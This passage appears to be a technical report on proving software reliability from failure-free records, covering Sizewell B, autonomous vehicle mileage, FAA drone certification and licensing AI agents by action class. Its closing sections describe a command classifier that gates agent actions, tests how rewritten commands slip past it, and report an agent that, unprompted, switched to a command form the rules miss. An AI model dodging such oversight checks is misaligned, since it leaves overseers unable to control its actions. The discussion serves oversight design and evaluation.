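Certifiers also need a failure-free operating record to protect against the possibility that the program is faulty. Nobody knows q_f, the probability of failure per demand if it is, but Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed in 2013 that the worst prior for q_f puts all its weight on a single value. Under the uniform prior, a program that has run without failure has a roughly even chance of going as long again without one. Under the worst prior, that chance is 83 percent if π, the probability that the program is fault-free, is 50 percent, and 97 percent if π is 90 percent. If π is only 10 percent,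 the chance is 48 percent, slightly worse than under the uniform prior.

An assessor can hardly argue that a language model is simple enough to be completely right, because it samples its output and takes almost any text as input. Strigini makes that argument for simple safety monitors, and adds that perfection becomes less likely as the environment grows more complex. A monitor that must also avoid false alarms has to accept some misses.

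### Road testing in 2019 and 2020

Zhao and colleagues developed their theorem to answer a RAND Corporation study. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND study used the zero-failure bound to calculate that an autonomous vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human rate.

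Suppose the maker aims for a vehicle a hundred times safer than human drivers. With 90 percent confidence before road testing that the maker has succeeded, the requirement falls to 69 million miles. With 10 percent confidence, it rises to 476 million. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, mention that Waymo had by then driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, less than even the lower requirement.

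The calculation also covers records with failures, for which the strong prior requires many more miles. For a fatality rate 20 percent below the human one, the RAND study required about 5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues calculated the mileage their method would require after 43 deaths, about the number expected over 5 billion miles at that rate. A uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles, and CBI with 90 percent prior confidence requires 79 billion.

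A failure changes the critic's best choice. After a clean record, the critic puts the assessor's confidence at the highest value of q it allows. After a fatality, putting it at the lowest possible value does more damage, because a nearly perfect vehicle would hardly ever have caused the fatality, so the evidence counts heavily against the vehicle being that safe. If q could be zero, one failure would reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later record could restore it. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no vehicle can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail.

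The same thing happens with a software agent. Suppose an assessor has 90 percent prior confidence that the agent's failure rate is at most one in 10,000, with a tolerance of one in a thousand and an assumed floor of one in a million. The assessor needs 830 trials if there are no failures, but about 7,660 if there is one. A classical plan that allows one failure from the start needs about 4,740. An assessor who claims a strong prior should therefore expect to need more trials than the classical plan if the agent fails once.

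The results looked practical for less demanding uses. In its example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, the 2019 study uses the values that led to 830 trials above and reports that under 1,000 failure-free miles are needed. For passenger cars, it calls how to support strong enough priors "an unsolved problem".

### A worst prior belongs to one claim and one record

Each result so far has a different worst-case prior. That prior places the doubt at q = 1 when there is no record, near 0.02 after 50 clean demands, and just above ε when the claim is about a tolerance. An assessor who takes a prior that is conservative for one purpose and uses it for another can get an optimistic answer, as Zhao and colleagues warned in 2020.

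Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that an agent's failure rate, q, is at most one in 10,000, and has seen 100 trials without a failure. The prior that gives the highest probability of failure on the next demand puts the remaining 10 percent at about q = 0.01. This prior gives 96 percent confidence that q is at most one in 1,000, which would meet a licence's 95 percent target. But another prior consistent with the assessor's belief gives only 91 percent, the lowest possible. An assessor who relied on the first prior would license the agent after 100 trials, when 830 are needed.

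*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a general form of the problem. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and states a probability for each. The record may contain any number of successes and failures, and the claim is that the next m demands will all succeed. The worst prior then puts each interval's probability at a single point, usually an endpoint, and a set of equations locates the points that are not endpoints. Earlier papers had solved special cases one at a time, so this result saves much work. It also makes explicit that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim, the record, the beliefs that the assessor can justify and the statistical model.

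Salako and Muhammad's main example measures how much the uniform prior contributes to Littlewood and Wright's stopping rule, which requires 4,602 failure-free demands for a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 without failure. They keep only three facts about the uniform prior: the probabilities it gives to q below 10^−6, to q between 10^−6 and 10^−4, and to q above 10^−4. With nothing else assumed, the requirement rises to 46,861. The uniform prior's shape within those ranges therefore reduced the requirement by about 42,000 demands, though the assessor may have had no evidence for that shape.

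Under CBI, claiming a 90 percent chance of handling the next 500 demands without failure requires 49,322 failure-free demands, and claiming an 82 percent chance for the next 1,000 requires 51,882. With the uniform prior, the same 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for all three claims, but under CBI each claim has a different worst-case prior.

These calculations allow for different prior beliefs about q, but not for errors in the model. They all assume independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

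### What could justify θ for a language-model agent

The road-testing papers suggest three sources for θ: the history of similar systems, simulated operation, and simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. None of them carries over easily to an agent built on a language model.

To use the history of earlier systems, Zhao and colleagues would take the fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, that turned out over long use to have no safety faults, then lower it to be cautious. Rushby and colleagues have two proposals for aviation software. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives are meant to exclude. The other is to count the systems in service that have never failed for that reason. They admit that both approaches have weaknesses.

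An assessor can use the zero-failure bound to calculate how much history this would take. To establish at 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of comparable agents fail on no more than one edit in 10,000, the assessor needs 29 comparable agents, all of which met that standard. Showing that a single agent meets it takes about 30,000 edits without a failure, so the full history would require roughly 870,000 scored edits to save 2,165 trials on the thirtieth agent. This could make sense if the records already existed. Even then, the assessor would have to argue that agents with different models, prompts and tools are comparable, and there is little basis for assuming so when the model is new.

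Simulated tasks cost less to run than real ones. An agent that has handled thousands of them without a failure deserves more confidence than one that hasn't, provided the simulation resembles the real work and the oracle detects failures. The assessor must not count the same runs in both θ and N.

For vehicles, safety subsystems are the most promising source of a high θ. A small program with no learned parts that can bring the car to a safe stop might justify a high θ for the whole vehicle. For the agent that repairs and resubmits failed computations, a similar program could cap the computing hours that each resubmission may use. An assessor might well be 90 percent sure that this program has no faults. But the program can't distinguish good repairs from bad ones, so it supports only a claim about excessive computing use, not one about wrong results. In general, θ is easiest to justify for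 failures that a simple rule can catch, and a licensing body that has such a rule has little need for a failure rate for them.

Researchers have recently tried to apply such methods directly to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called HIP-LLM. Xingyu Zhao, who was first author on both road-testing papers, is a co-author. HIP-LLM groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. Subdomains in the same domain share a prior, so evidence about one also affects belief about the others. The assessor gives ranges for the parameters of the shared prior, and the framework reports the range of results they produce, called an envelope.

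Like CBI, HIP-LLM uses many priors, but all of them come from particular families of curves. The upper end of the envelope is the worst result within those families, which may be much better than the worst result that the assessor's evidence allows. HIP-LLM also takes the parameter ranges as given, without supplying evidence for them. The paper restricts the framework to separate tasks in fresh sessions and explicitly excludes agents that carry memory or tool results from one task to the next. It treats the definition of a failure for a language model as an open question.

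Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply HIP-LLM to a system that reads the official hazard statements for chemicals from saved web pages. They ran three models ten times on each of nine substances. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, but the envelope for its average failure probability still spanned 0.05 percent to 3.6 percent, a factor of about 70, depending only on which prior in the set was used. Tunctürk and colleagues used the default set and did not justify it with evidence about earlier models.

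They say the envelope is probably still too narrow, because ten runs on one substance are not ten independent trials. When they counted substances instead of runs, the envelope's upper end rose to 34 percent.

Earlier knowledge does affect one result. None of the three models failed on substances with a single hazard statement, but the upper ends of their envelopes for those substances were 7.6, 11.5 and 13.7 percent, in the same order as their failures on substances with several statements. That seems right, since a model that often fails on the harder pages should be trusted less on the easy ones. But the size of the adjustment comes from the shared prior, so it needs justification as much as θ does.

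### The objection that θ is an opinion

A sceptic can fairly object that this method replaces trials with somebody's opinion. If an assessor puts θ at 90 percent instead of 80, the number of clean trials required falls from 1,731 to 830. It is hard to see what evidence about an agent could justify one figure over the other, and a developer who wants a licence has an incentive to argue for the higher one. Bishop and colleagues themselves note that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme ends of distributions, which is roughly what a claim of one failure in 10,000 requires.

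Strigini replies that people who use formal methods have to state their assumptions and argue for them. A regulator can ask where the 90 percent came from, which verification results it relies on, and how often similar confidence has proved wrong. Zhao and colleagues add that a disappointing result is also useful, because it shows which evidence is missing and therefore what the developer should verify next.

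An assessor who refuses to state θ still has a prior opinion. Suppose an assessor initially gives an agent only a 10 percent chance of meeting the standard of one in 10,000. After 2,995 clean trials, the agent passes the classical test at 95 percent confidence, but this assessor's worst-case confidence that it meets the tolerance of one in a thousand is just 62 percent. Anyone who reads the classical figure as the probability that this agent is safe has implicitly assumed a more favourable prior.

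The reply is a good reason to make θ explicit, but not to accept a high value. Scrutiny can expose a bad argument for a θ of 90 percent, and for language-model agents there is hardly any such argument yet. Until there is, a licensing body has little reason to grant a θ above 56 percent, the point at which CBI starts to reduce the number of trials needed. It should ask for at least the 2,995 failure-free trials that the zero-failure bound requires.

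## How safety-critical software has been certified with these bounds

Engineers tested the software that shuts down Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in Suffolk, England, on 5,000 simulated demands. A tolerance of one failure per thousand demands requires a test of 2,995. The engineers ran the test after regulators had licensed the reactor, so the regulators made their decision without the bound.

### How the regulators licensed Sizewell B

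Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerised primary safety system. According to Hansard (1989), the parliamentary record, the design paired it with a secondary system that used no computers. The primary system was to protect against all faults, and the secondary only against the "less unlikely faults". For faults that both cover, a shutdown fails only if both systems fail.

Under the original requirement, Sizewell B's primary system could fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. In Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister said that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

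Critics focused on the program's size, about 100,000 lines of code. In a letter reported by The Independent, the British Computer Society judged the program too long and complex to be completely reliable and wanted a better secondary system. The newspaper also reported that the government's own safety advisers feared that the software would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system would not be a sufficient backup.

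Nuclear Electric had three kinds of evidence: the quality of the development process, extensive testing, and static analysis, which examines code without running it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) calls the static analysis the largest exercise of its type ever attempted, but some of the more complex code could not be analysed this way. The mix of test cases did not match the mix of demands the system would meet in operation, so nobody could calculate a failure-rate bound from the test results.

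According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that this evidence supported a bound of one in 10,000 with enough confidence. Reviewers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 would be enough for the primary system, partly because the simpler secondary system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure on the qualitative evidence, and the statistical test took place some time after the reactor was licensed.

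### What 5,000 demands could settle

Bishop and Povyakalo give the figure of 5,000 simulated demands. If none of these produced a failure, the test supports 99.3 percent confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000, but only 39 percent confidence that it is below the original requirement of one in 10,000. A system that fails three times as often as that requirement allows would still have a 22 percent chance of completing all 5,000 demands without a failure. The test therefore supported the figure the regulators had accepted, but it could not resolve the experts' original disagreement.

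Littlewood instead mentions a test of about 46,000 demands at Sizewell, enough to support a rate of one failure in 10,000 demands with 99 percent confidence, which would have met the original requirement. The smaller number of demands is more likely to be right, because Bishop and colleagues, including Littlewood, credit the test in their later paper only with supporting one in 1,000.

Either total is valid only if the tests met the condition on matching demands. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, warn that a plant model can violate this condition even when it generates only inputs that the plant could produce.

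The primary system has four hardware divisions that vote on whether to shut the reactor down. The engineers also tested only one of these divisions, as Bishop and Povyakalo (2022) explain in *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System*. This is acceptable if all four divisions run the same software and the voting works, because any software fault in one division is then in all of them. If each division ran a different program, the same tests would give no bound for the whole system, since the three untested divisions could fail together and outvote the one that worked.

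Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody clearly recorded how confident the assessors were in the figure of one in 1,000, how confident the regulator needed to be, or what anyone did about the remaining doubt. After the licensing, the government's advisers set up a study group, chaired by one of Bishop's co-authors. It recommended that regulators define how much confidence an "adequate" safety case needs. British safety law already expected operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and the group discussed a companion principle, "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable". Regulators had not adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

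British practice did change in other ways. The reissued Safety Assessment Principles for nuclear plants require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software, and they require an independent assessment of the test programme. Statistical testing also moved to an earlier stage. *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, records a proposal by EDF and AREVA for testing their later reactor design, the UK EPR. They proposed 5,000 tests on the protection equipment and possibly 50,000 on a simulator. If the simulator is accurate, 50,000 runs without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 10,000, the figure that the Sizewell experts could not agree on.

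Engineers have also used the method for less demanding targets. *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System* (Gough and Kuball, 2014) reports a successful use on replacement equipment at the Dungeness B power station. *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing* (Walker, 2024) describes an EDF project that showed with high confidence that a system with paired relays fails on fewer than one demand in 100. The testing cost about £50,000 to £70,000. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more, although pandemic restrictions stretched the whole project to around two years. The team also ran functional tests, chosen to exercise particular features, rather than rely on the statistical result alone.

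### How much a second system can add

The simplest way to estimate the probability that a system and its backup both fail is to multiply their individual failure probabilities. This is valid only if the two fail independently. In experiments, separately written programs did not, because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for any program to handle.

Littlewood proposes a more careful calculation. If the secondary system is simple enough, an assessor can argue that it probably has no design fault at all. In case it does have one, the assessor assumes the worst, that it fails on every demand where the primary system fails. Then

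$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{primary fails}) \times P(\text{secondary has a fault})$$

If the primary system has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a demand and the secondary has a one in 100 chance of containing a fault, the bound on the chance that both fail on a demand is one in 100,000. Showing that directly with 99 percent confidence would take about 460,000 demands without a failure, a hundred times as many as it takes to show the primary system's one in 1,000.

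The calculation still assumes that the primary system is no more likely to fail when the secondary has a fault. Littlewood finds this much more plausible than assuming that the two systems fail independently. It could still be wrong if, for example, the same misunderstanding of the plant affected both designs. At Sizewell, the secondary system also did not cover some rare faults that the primary did, so the multiplication would not apply to those faults.

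The same reasoning applies to the agent that repairs and resubmits failed computations. Suppose we infer from a clean record that it submits a runaway job on at most one occasion in 1,000, and an assessor is 90 percent sure that the program capping its computing hours has no fault. The chance that the agent submits a runaway job and the cap fails to stop it is then at most one in 10,000 on any occasion.

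### The limit on very low failure rates

Flight-control software on civil aircraft has a target failure probability of one in a billion per hour, which is much stricter than the target for a reactor's protection system. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing the software before it enters service cannot establish such a rate.

For a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the zero-failure bound requires t hours without a failure, where

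$$t = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{\lambda}$$

For λ = 10^−9 and 99 percent confidence, t is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years of continuous running. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 525 years. Some railway signalling applications apparently require a rate a thousand times lower.

Debugging does not get round the limit. An assessor can fit a model to a program's failures as engineers fix its faults, then estimate its current reliability from the trend. In one of Littlewood's examples, a command and control system had run for 6,380 seconds by its 40th failure, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds.

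Testing has diminishing returns because it finds the most frequent faults first. In a large study of IBM systems that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would show up only about once in 5,000 years. Testers have almost no chance of finding any particular fault of this kind, and fixing it would barely change the failure rate. A program with thousands of such faults could still fail fairly often.

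Littlewood is equally doubtful about inferring very high reliability from good development practice. He says there is no evidence that good practice is sufficient, and that even a process with a strong average record would produce some below-average programs. But the limit applies only to what someone can show in advance. He accepts that recent civil aircraft have performed in service as reliably as was claimed, while the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket showed that equally competent engineers can be wrong.

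For a software agent that makes 200 edits a day, the lowest failure rate that testing can practically demonstrate is far higher than one in a billion. The next table shows how much failure-free operation would be needed to support a bound at 95 percent confidence, and how long a human reviewer would take to score the edits at one minute each.

| Tolerance | Clean edits | Time at 200 edits a day | Reviewing time |
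|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 days | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 4 years | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 41 years | 50,000 hours |

A developer can shorten the times in the third column by running many copies of the agent at once, which nobody can do cheaply with a reactor. The reviewing time in the fourth column stays the same however many copies run, so it is likely to set the practical limit unless a program can reliably recognise a bad edit.

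### Road miles

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated that 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal.

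Estimating the fatality rate takes far more driving than showing that it is no worse than the human rate. An assessor would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or some 400 years for the same 100 vehicles.

Less severe outcomes are much easier to test because they are more common. American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A vehicle that drove about 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher than the human one. Google's fleet had driven nearly far enough to test its crash rate this way, but it had already had 11 crashes, and the test allows none. An assessor who uses a good injury record to support a claim about deaths must also argue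 that the two rates rise and fall together, because a vehicle with few minor collisions might still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show acceptable fatality rates by test-driving before release. However, the 12.5 years depends on fleet size, and 5,000 vehicles at the same pace would cover the 275 million miles in three months. A company with that many driverless vehicles on public roads would normally already have permission to operate them, so the mileage could support a decision to continue or expand operations but would come too late for the first licence.

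The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on a fleet's death rate at about 300/M per 100 million miles after M million driverless miles without a death. At 100 million miles the bound is 3, almost three times the human rate of 1.09. Lowering the bound to the human rate takes about 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one death if the assessor had planned to allow for one. All those miles would have to come from the same version of the driving software, or from versions the assessor can justify treating as one.

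Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for human drivers was the fatality rate for all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the benchmark and so increase the mileage required.

### Delivery drones

A clean record counts for more in the approval of small drones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has a "durability and reliability" process for low-risk unmanned designs. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes this process as the first of its kind in the world. The standards body ASTM gives guidance on planning the demonstration flights in its *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020).

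The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's MK27-2 cover a delivery drone that weighs up to 89 pounds and is meant to fly over people and beyond the pilot's sight, with one pilot supervising up to 20 aircraft. The FAA (2024) describes the same maximum ratio for Wing's smaller delivery drone, the Hummingbird.

Amazon has to fly the drone across its whole operating range and up to every limit it wants approved. No failure may lead to loss of control, departure from the permitted area, an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone, or "loss of flight". Loss of flight includes any inability to complete the flight as planned, so a drone that lands gently by parachute in the wrong place fails the test. The flights must include the highest number of aircraft per pilot and must not depend on exceptional piloting skill.

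A commenter asked the FAA what percentage of failures would be acceptable, and the agency answered that none would. Another asked whether the tests were meant to show compliance with a quantitative safety objective. The FAA replied that applicants demonstrate reliability by successfully accumulating flight hours, but did not name a failure rate or a confidence level. The required hours depend on where the drone will operate, with fewer required for rural farm work than for city deliveries.

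Outsiders cannot judge whether the flight hours are enough without a stated tolerance for failures, which would depend on what the drones fly over. They can still calculate the bound that a given number of hours supports. A thousand flight hours without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of about one failure in 334 hours. If the true rate were that high, a pilot supervising 20 drones that each flew five hours a day would see a failure roughly every three days.

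The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA not to restart the count automatically after a failure if the applicant could find the cause and validate a fix. The FAA replied that it did not intend to require such analysis and would agree on the means of compliance with each applicant. Unlimited restarts would weaken this test, as they do the test for agents, so the number of failed attempts matters in both.

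The FAA also declined to examine how applicants develop their software. The European aviation regulator had suggested requiring a structured development process for critical software, and two members of the public wanted the standard used for crewed aircraft. The FAA answered that testing the whole aircraft would give enough confidence for a design with such low risk. Its approach was nearly the reverse of the one at Sizewell, where regulators relied on the development process and code analysis, and had no representative test.

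Besides completing flights without failures, applicants must cause failures on purpose, for example by stopping a propulsion unit or cutting the radio link, and show that the drone remains under control and inside its permitted area. These tests cover events that might never occur in a thousand ordinary flight hours. Batteries and other parts essential to flight also need life limits or mandatory maintenance instructions.

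The permission is also narrow. The FAA writes the limits established in testing into the type certificate. The certificate approves only the design, and delivery companies need separate approval to operate. The pilot must always be able to re-route a drone or end its flight safely. The avionics company Honeywell asked the FAA to let an automated system perform these functions instead, but the agency refused because the pilot is directly responsible for the operation.

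### Service history as evidence

Software already in wide use has a much larger operating record than any test can provide. IEC 61508 allows developers to argue from this record, an approach it calls *proven in use*. A thousand installations running continuously for a year accumulate about 8.8 million hours. If none has failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about one failure per 2.9 million hours.

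That calculation holds only if the standard's conditions are met: identical versions, matching inputs and adequate detection of failures. Detection is especially doubtful when the evidence comes from customers. If they report only one failure in ten, a year without reports supports a failure-rate bound ten times higher than if they reported every failure. Bishop and colleagues add that the standard does not specify how confident assessors should be that a system has reached its safety integrity level. Two assessors could therefore accept the same history for the same level with quite different degrees of confidence.

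The developer of a software agent may likewise have records of millions of past actions that drew no complaint. A user who never opens an edited file won't report an error in it, so the number of actions that somebody checked is a better starting point for N than the number the agent performed.

### What stood behind the clean record

| Case | Tolerance | Could a clean record support it before release? | Other evidence | Remaining safeguard |
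|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B | First 1 in 10,000 demands, then 1 in 1,000 | Yes for the second figure, with about 4,600 demands at 99% | Development process, static analysis, functional tests | Secondary system, for the more likely faults |
| Road vehicles in 2016 | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | No, with the fleets of the time | Injury and crash records | Trained operator during most tests |
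| Amazon's drone | No rate given in the FAA's replies | Yes, for hours agreed with the FAA | Deliberately caused failures, life limits on parts | Pilot who can re-route or end a flight |

At Sizewell, the reviewers reached a testable tolerance by changing the requirement after the evidence had fallen short of it. This was legitimate if the secondary system was reliable enough to compensate, and the reviewers had a specific reason to think it was. But a developer whose agent has 3,000 clean edits, when the harm calls for a tolerance of one in 100,000, has an incentive to find a similar reason. Before the licensing body accepts one in 1,000 instead, it should ask which safeguard reduces the risk by the remaining factor of 100, and what evidence supports that safeguard apart from the agent's own record. If the only safeguard is a person who checks each edit, the body cannot justify removing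 that person.

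## Choosing the class of actions that a licence covers

Engineers could test Sizewell B's software to its tolerance because one failure in 1,000 demands is a modest target, a simulator can produce thousands of demands, and every simulated incident has one right response. Developers of autonomous vehicles could not do the same before release, because their target was about one death in 92 million miles. A body that licenses a software agent can make testing practical by choosing a class of actions that comes up often and whose failures are easy to recognise and do limited harm, rather than asking whether the agent is safe in general. An agent that edits files 200 times a day takes a day and a half to produce the 299 trials needed for a 1 percent tolerance.

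Some designs for software agents already set separate approval rules for each class of action. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that lets its agent apply dependency patches (small updates to outside code that a program relies on) unattended, because the team trusts its test suite and vulnerability scanner to catch mistakes. For any change to the authentication module, the team requires a human-approved plan and then review at each step. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, the rule also depends on where the agent acts. The agent may make a change freely in a development environment but needs approval to make the same change in production.

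But narrow classes can have too few trials. The team in the example reviews its rules after dependency updates have run for a quarter without incident. If it applied three patches a week, it has only 39 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.4 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### Pooling and splitting a record

Suppose an agent has made 600 edits without a failure. Taken together, they support an upper bound of 0.5 percent on its failure rate. If the licensing body splits them into ten classes of 60 edits, the bound for each class rises to 4.9 percent. Bringing every class down to 0.5 percent would take 5,980 failure-free edits in total.

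The pooled bound looks ten times better, but it applies to a different quantity. Write w_i for the share of edits that belong to class i and q_i for the agent's failure probability in that class. The pooled record bounds the average

$$\bar q = \sum_i w_i\, q_i$$

If this average is at most 0.5 percent and a class makes up a tenth of the edits, the agent could still fail on 5 percent of the edits in that class, as long as it never failed in the other nine classes. So the pooled record gives almost exactly the same upper bound on the failure rate for a single class as the class's own 60 edits do.

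The average is the right quantity if the licence covers all ten classes, the agent will meet them in the same proportions as before, and every failure costs the same. Only the total number of failures then matters. If the costs differ, the body has to assume that all the failures fall in the costliest class. For example, if a failure costs $5 in nine of the classes and $400 in the tenth, the pooled bound of 0.5 percent guarantees only that the expected loss is at most $2 per edit (0.5 percent of $400).

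Splitting raises the failure-rate bound most for rare classes. A class that makes up one edit in 100 accounts for only six of the 600 trials, so its own bound is 39 percent.

### When pooling is defensible

Pooling classes of actions makes sense when their failures would have the same cause. Suppose an agent edits documentation and tests with the same tool. If the tool corrupts files in an old character encoding, it will do so in both classes, so clean documentation edits are also evidence about test edits, as long as such files are about equally common in both. But only a test edit can produce a test that passes whatever the program does, so documentation edits provide no evidence about how often that happens. A licensing body could therefore pool the two classes to bound the rate of file corruption, but count only test edits when bounding the rate of worthless tests.

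Some statistical methods lie between pooling and splitting. They let each group's estimate borrow information from the others, as the shared prior in HIP-LLM does. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) holds that borrowing is justified when a real hierarchy makes the groups at least partly exchangeable, as with schools or hospitals. Groups are exchangeable if, before seeing any results, the assessor has no reason to expect one to do better than another. An assessor who knows that business logic is harder to edit than documentation cannot treat those two classes as exchangeable.

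*When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025), a paper on forecasting demand for goods that sell irregularly, gives a formula for how much to borrow. A group with n trials of its own puts a weight of

$$\frac{n}{n+\varphi}$$

on its own record and the rest on the group average. The constant φ acts like a number of extra trials and is larger when the groups are more alike. Suppose φ is 300, the average failure rate is 0.1 percent, and the agent has failed on six of 60 edits in one class. That class's own record has a weight of one sixth, so the combined estimate is 1.75 percent, although the agent failed on 10 percent of the edits.

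Such estimates are more accurate on average than separate ones if the model is correct and conditions are stable. The paper does not claim this for cases where the group average is wrong or out of date. A licensing body also has a different aim from average accuracy. If it relied on the combined estimate, it would pass this class at a 2 percent tolerance, but the good results in the other classes would not help the people who depend on this one.

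Medical researchers run the same risk in basket trials, which test one treatment in several groups of patients. According to *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024), analysing each group separately should keep the error rates at their planned level, whereas borrowing information across groups pulls their estimates towards a common mean and can inflate the error rates. Assessing each type of action separately is therefore the safer default for a licence, and a developer who wants to pool several types should have to argue that their failures share a cause.

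The body also has to set the boundaries between classes before it sees any failures. An agent that fails on 5 percent of edits will fail on about three edits in 60. Its developer can probably find something those three had in common, such as very long files, and propose a class that leaves such files out. The remaining record has no failures only because the developer chose the class to exclude them.

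### Sorting commands into classes

Taneja and Weber have built a system that draws the boundaries of action classes in advance. They work for Pheo, which sells the system, and their evaluation did not compare it with a competitor's product.

When an agent is about to run a command, a program sorts the command into one of 33 action classes, such as edits to tests, changes to dependencies, access to credentials, or deployment. The program applies fixed rules only to the text of the command, not to the agent's explanation or past record, so nobody can move an action into a licensed class by describing it differently. A command that fits several classes goes into the most severe one, and a command that fits none goes into a general class for shell commands. The same command always gets the same class within one release of the software, so nobody can change the classes to exclude failures.

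Because the system counts separately for each resource and class, a clean record of editing documentation in one repository counts for nothing in another repository, or towards reading credentials in the same one. Taneja and Weber propose these thresholds for a licence at 95 percent confidence:

| Tolerance | Action classes | Clean approvals in a row | Average approvals to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
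| 10% | Documentation, tests, reading, administration of issues and pull requests (8 classes) | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | General shell commands, boilerplate, screen interaction (5 classes) | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | Business logic, dependencies, merges, typed input (7 classes) | 149 | 965 |
| 0% | The 13 most severe classes | No number is enough | – |

The last column takes into account restarts after a rejection and assumes an agent whose failure rate equals the tolerance. The record also contains only actions that a human approved, so it partly measures how well the reviewer caught mistakes.

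These tolerance bands are a proposal. The product as sold applies the same threshold of ten clean approvals to all 20 classes that can qualify, and Taneja and Weber acknowledge that ten is far too few by their own calculation.

Splitting by resource requires many more approvals. An operator with 20 repositories who wants the agent to edit business logic unattended in all of them needs at least 2,980 clean approvals. Taneja and Weber accept that pooling across repositories would reduce this number, but they prefer to keep the records isolated and the rule simple enough for an auditor to check by counting. Pooling seems easier to defend for documentation, which is much the same task in every repository, than for business logic, where a correct edit depends on what the program is for.

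*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also keeps a record for each skill, but it doesn't require an unbroken run. It measures the share of outputs in a fixed-length window that a human had to correct, and a person must also authorise each promotion. This allows for an occasional error, but the windows have to be long, because one correction in 20 outputs is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 21.6 percent.

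### How well the sorting works

The general class for shell commands itself pools unlike actions, because it includes every command that the rules don't recognise. Taneja and Weber had a live agent install 53 skills, which are packages of instructions for agents. The system stopped the agent 170 times, and 145 of those commands fell into the general class. If the first 59 approved commands in that class only listed files or checked version numbers, they provide little evidence about the next command, which could be almost anything.

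Taneja and Weber checked 50 ordinary commands that the system had held for review and found that 49 were in the right class. They then rewrote commands whose class was not in dispute, using eight techniques that left the commands' effects unchanged. A rewrite counted as resolved if the program put it in a class at least as severe as the original's. The program resolved 75 percent of the 59 cases, or 52 percent when each technique is given equal weight.

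Taneja and Weber don't claim that their rules stop someone who is trying to evade them. But an agent can also get past the rules without bad intent. During one ordinary installation, an agent hit a problem and, unprompted, switched to a form of command that the rules are known to miss.

A clean record is weak evidence that every command in a licensed class belongs there. Suppose one command in 500 belongs to a much more severe class. A run of 59 commands has an 89 percent chance of containing none of them. The licence would then cover actions that the licensing body meant to exclude and that never appeared in the record.

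### Deriving the tolerance from the harm

Taneja and Weber leave the tolerance to the operator, since a two-person startup and a regulated bank may reasonably choose differently. Their proposed bands rank the classes by severity but don't account for how much harm a failure does. At the 10 percent tolerance for test edits, an agent that makes 200 of them a day could make 20 bad ones a day. Few teams would accept that if each bad edit hid a fault in the program.

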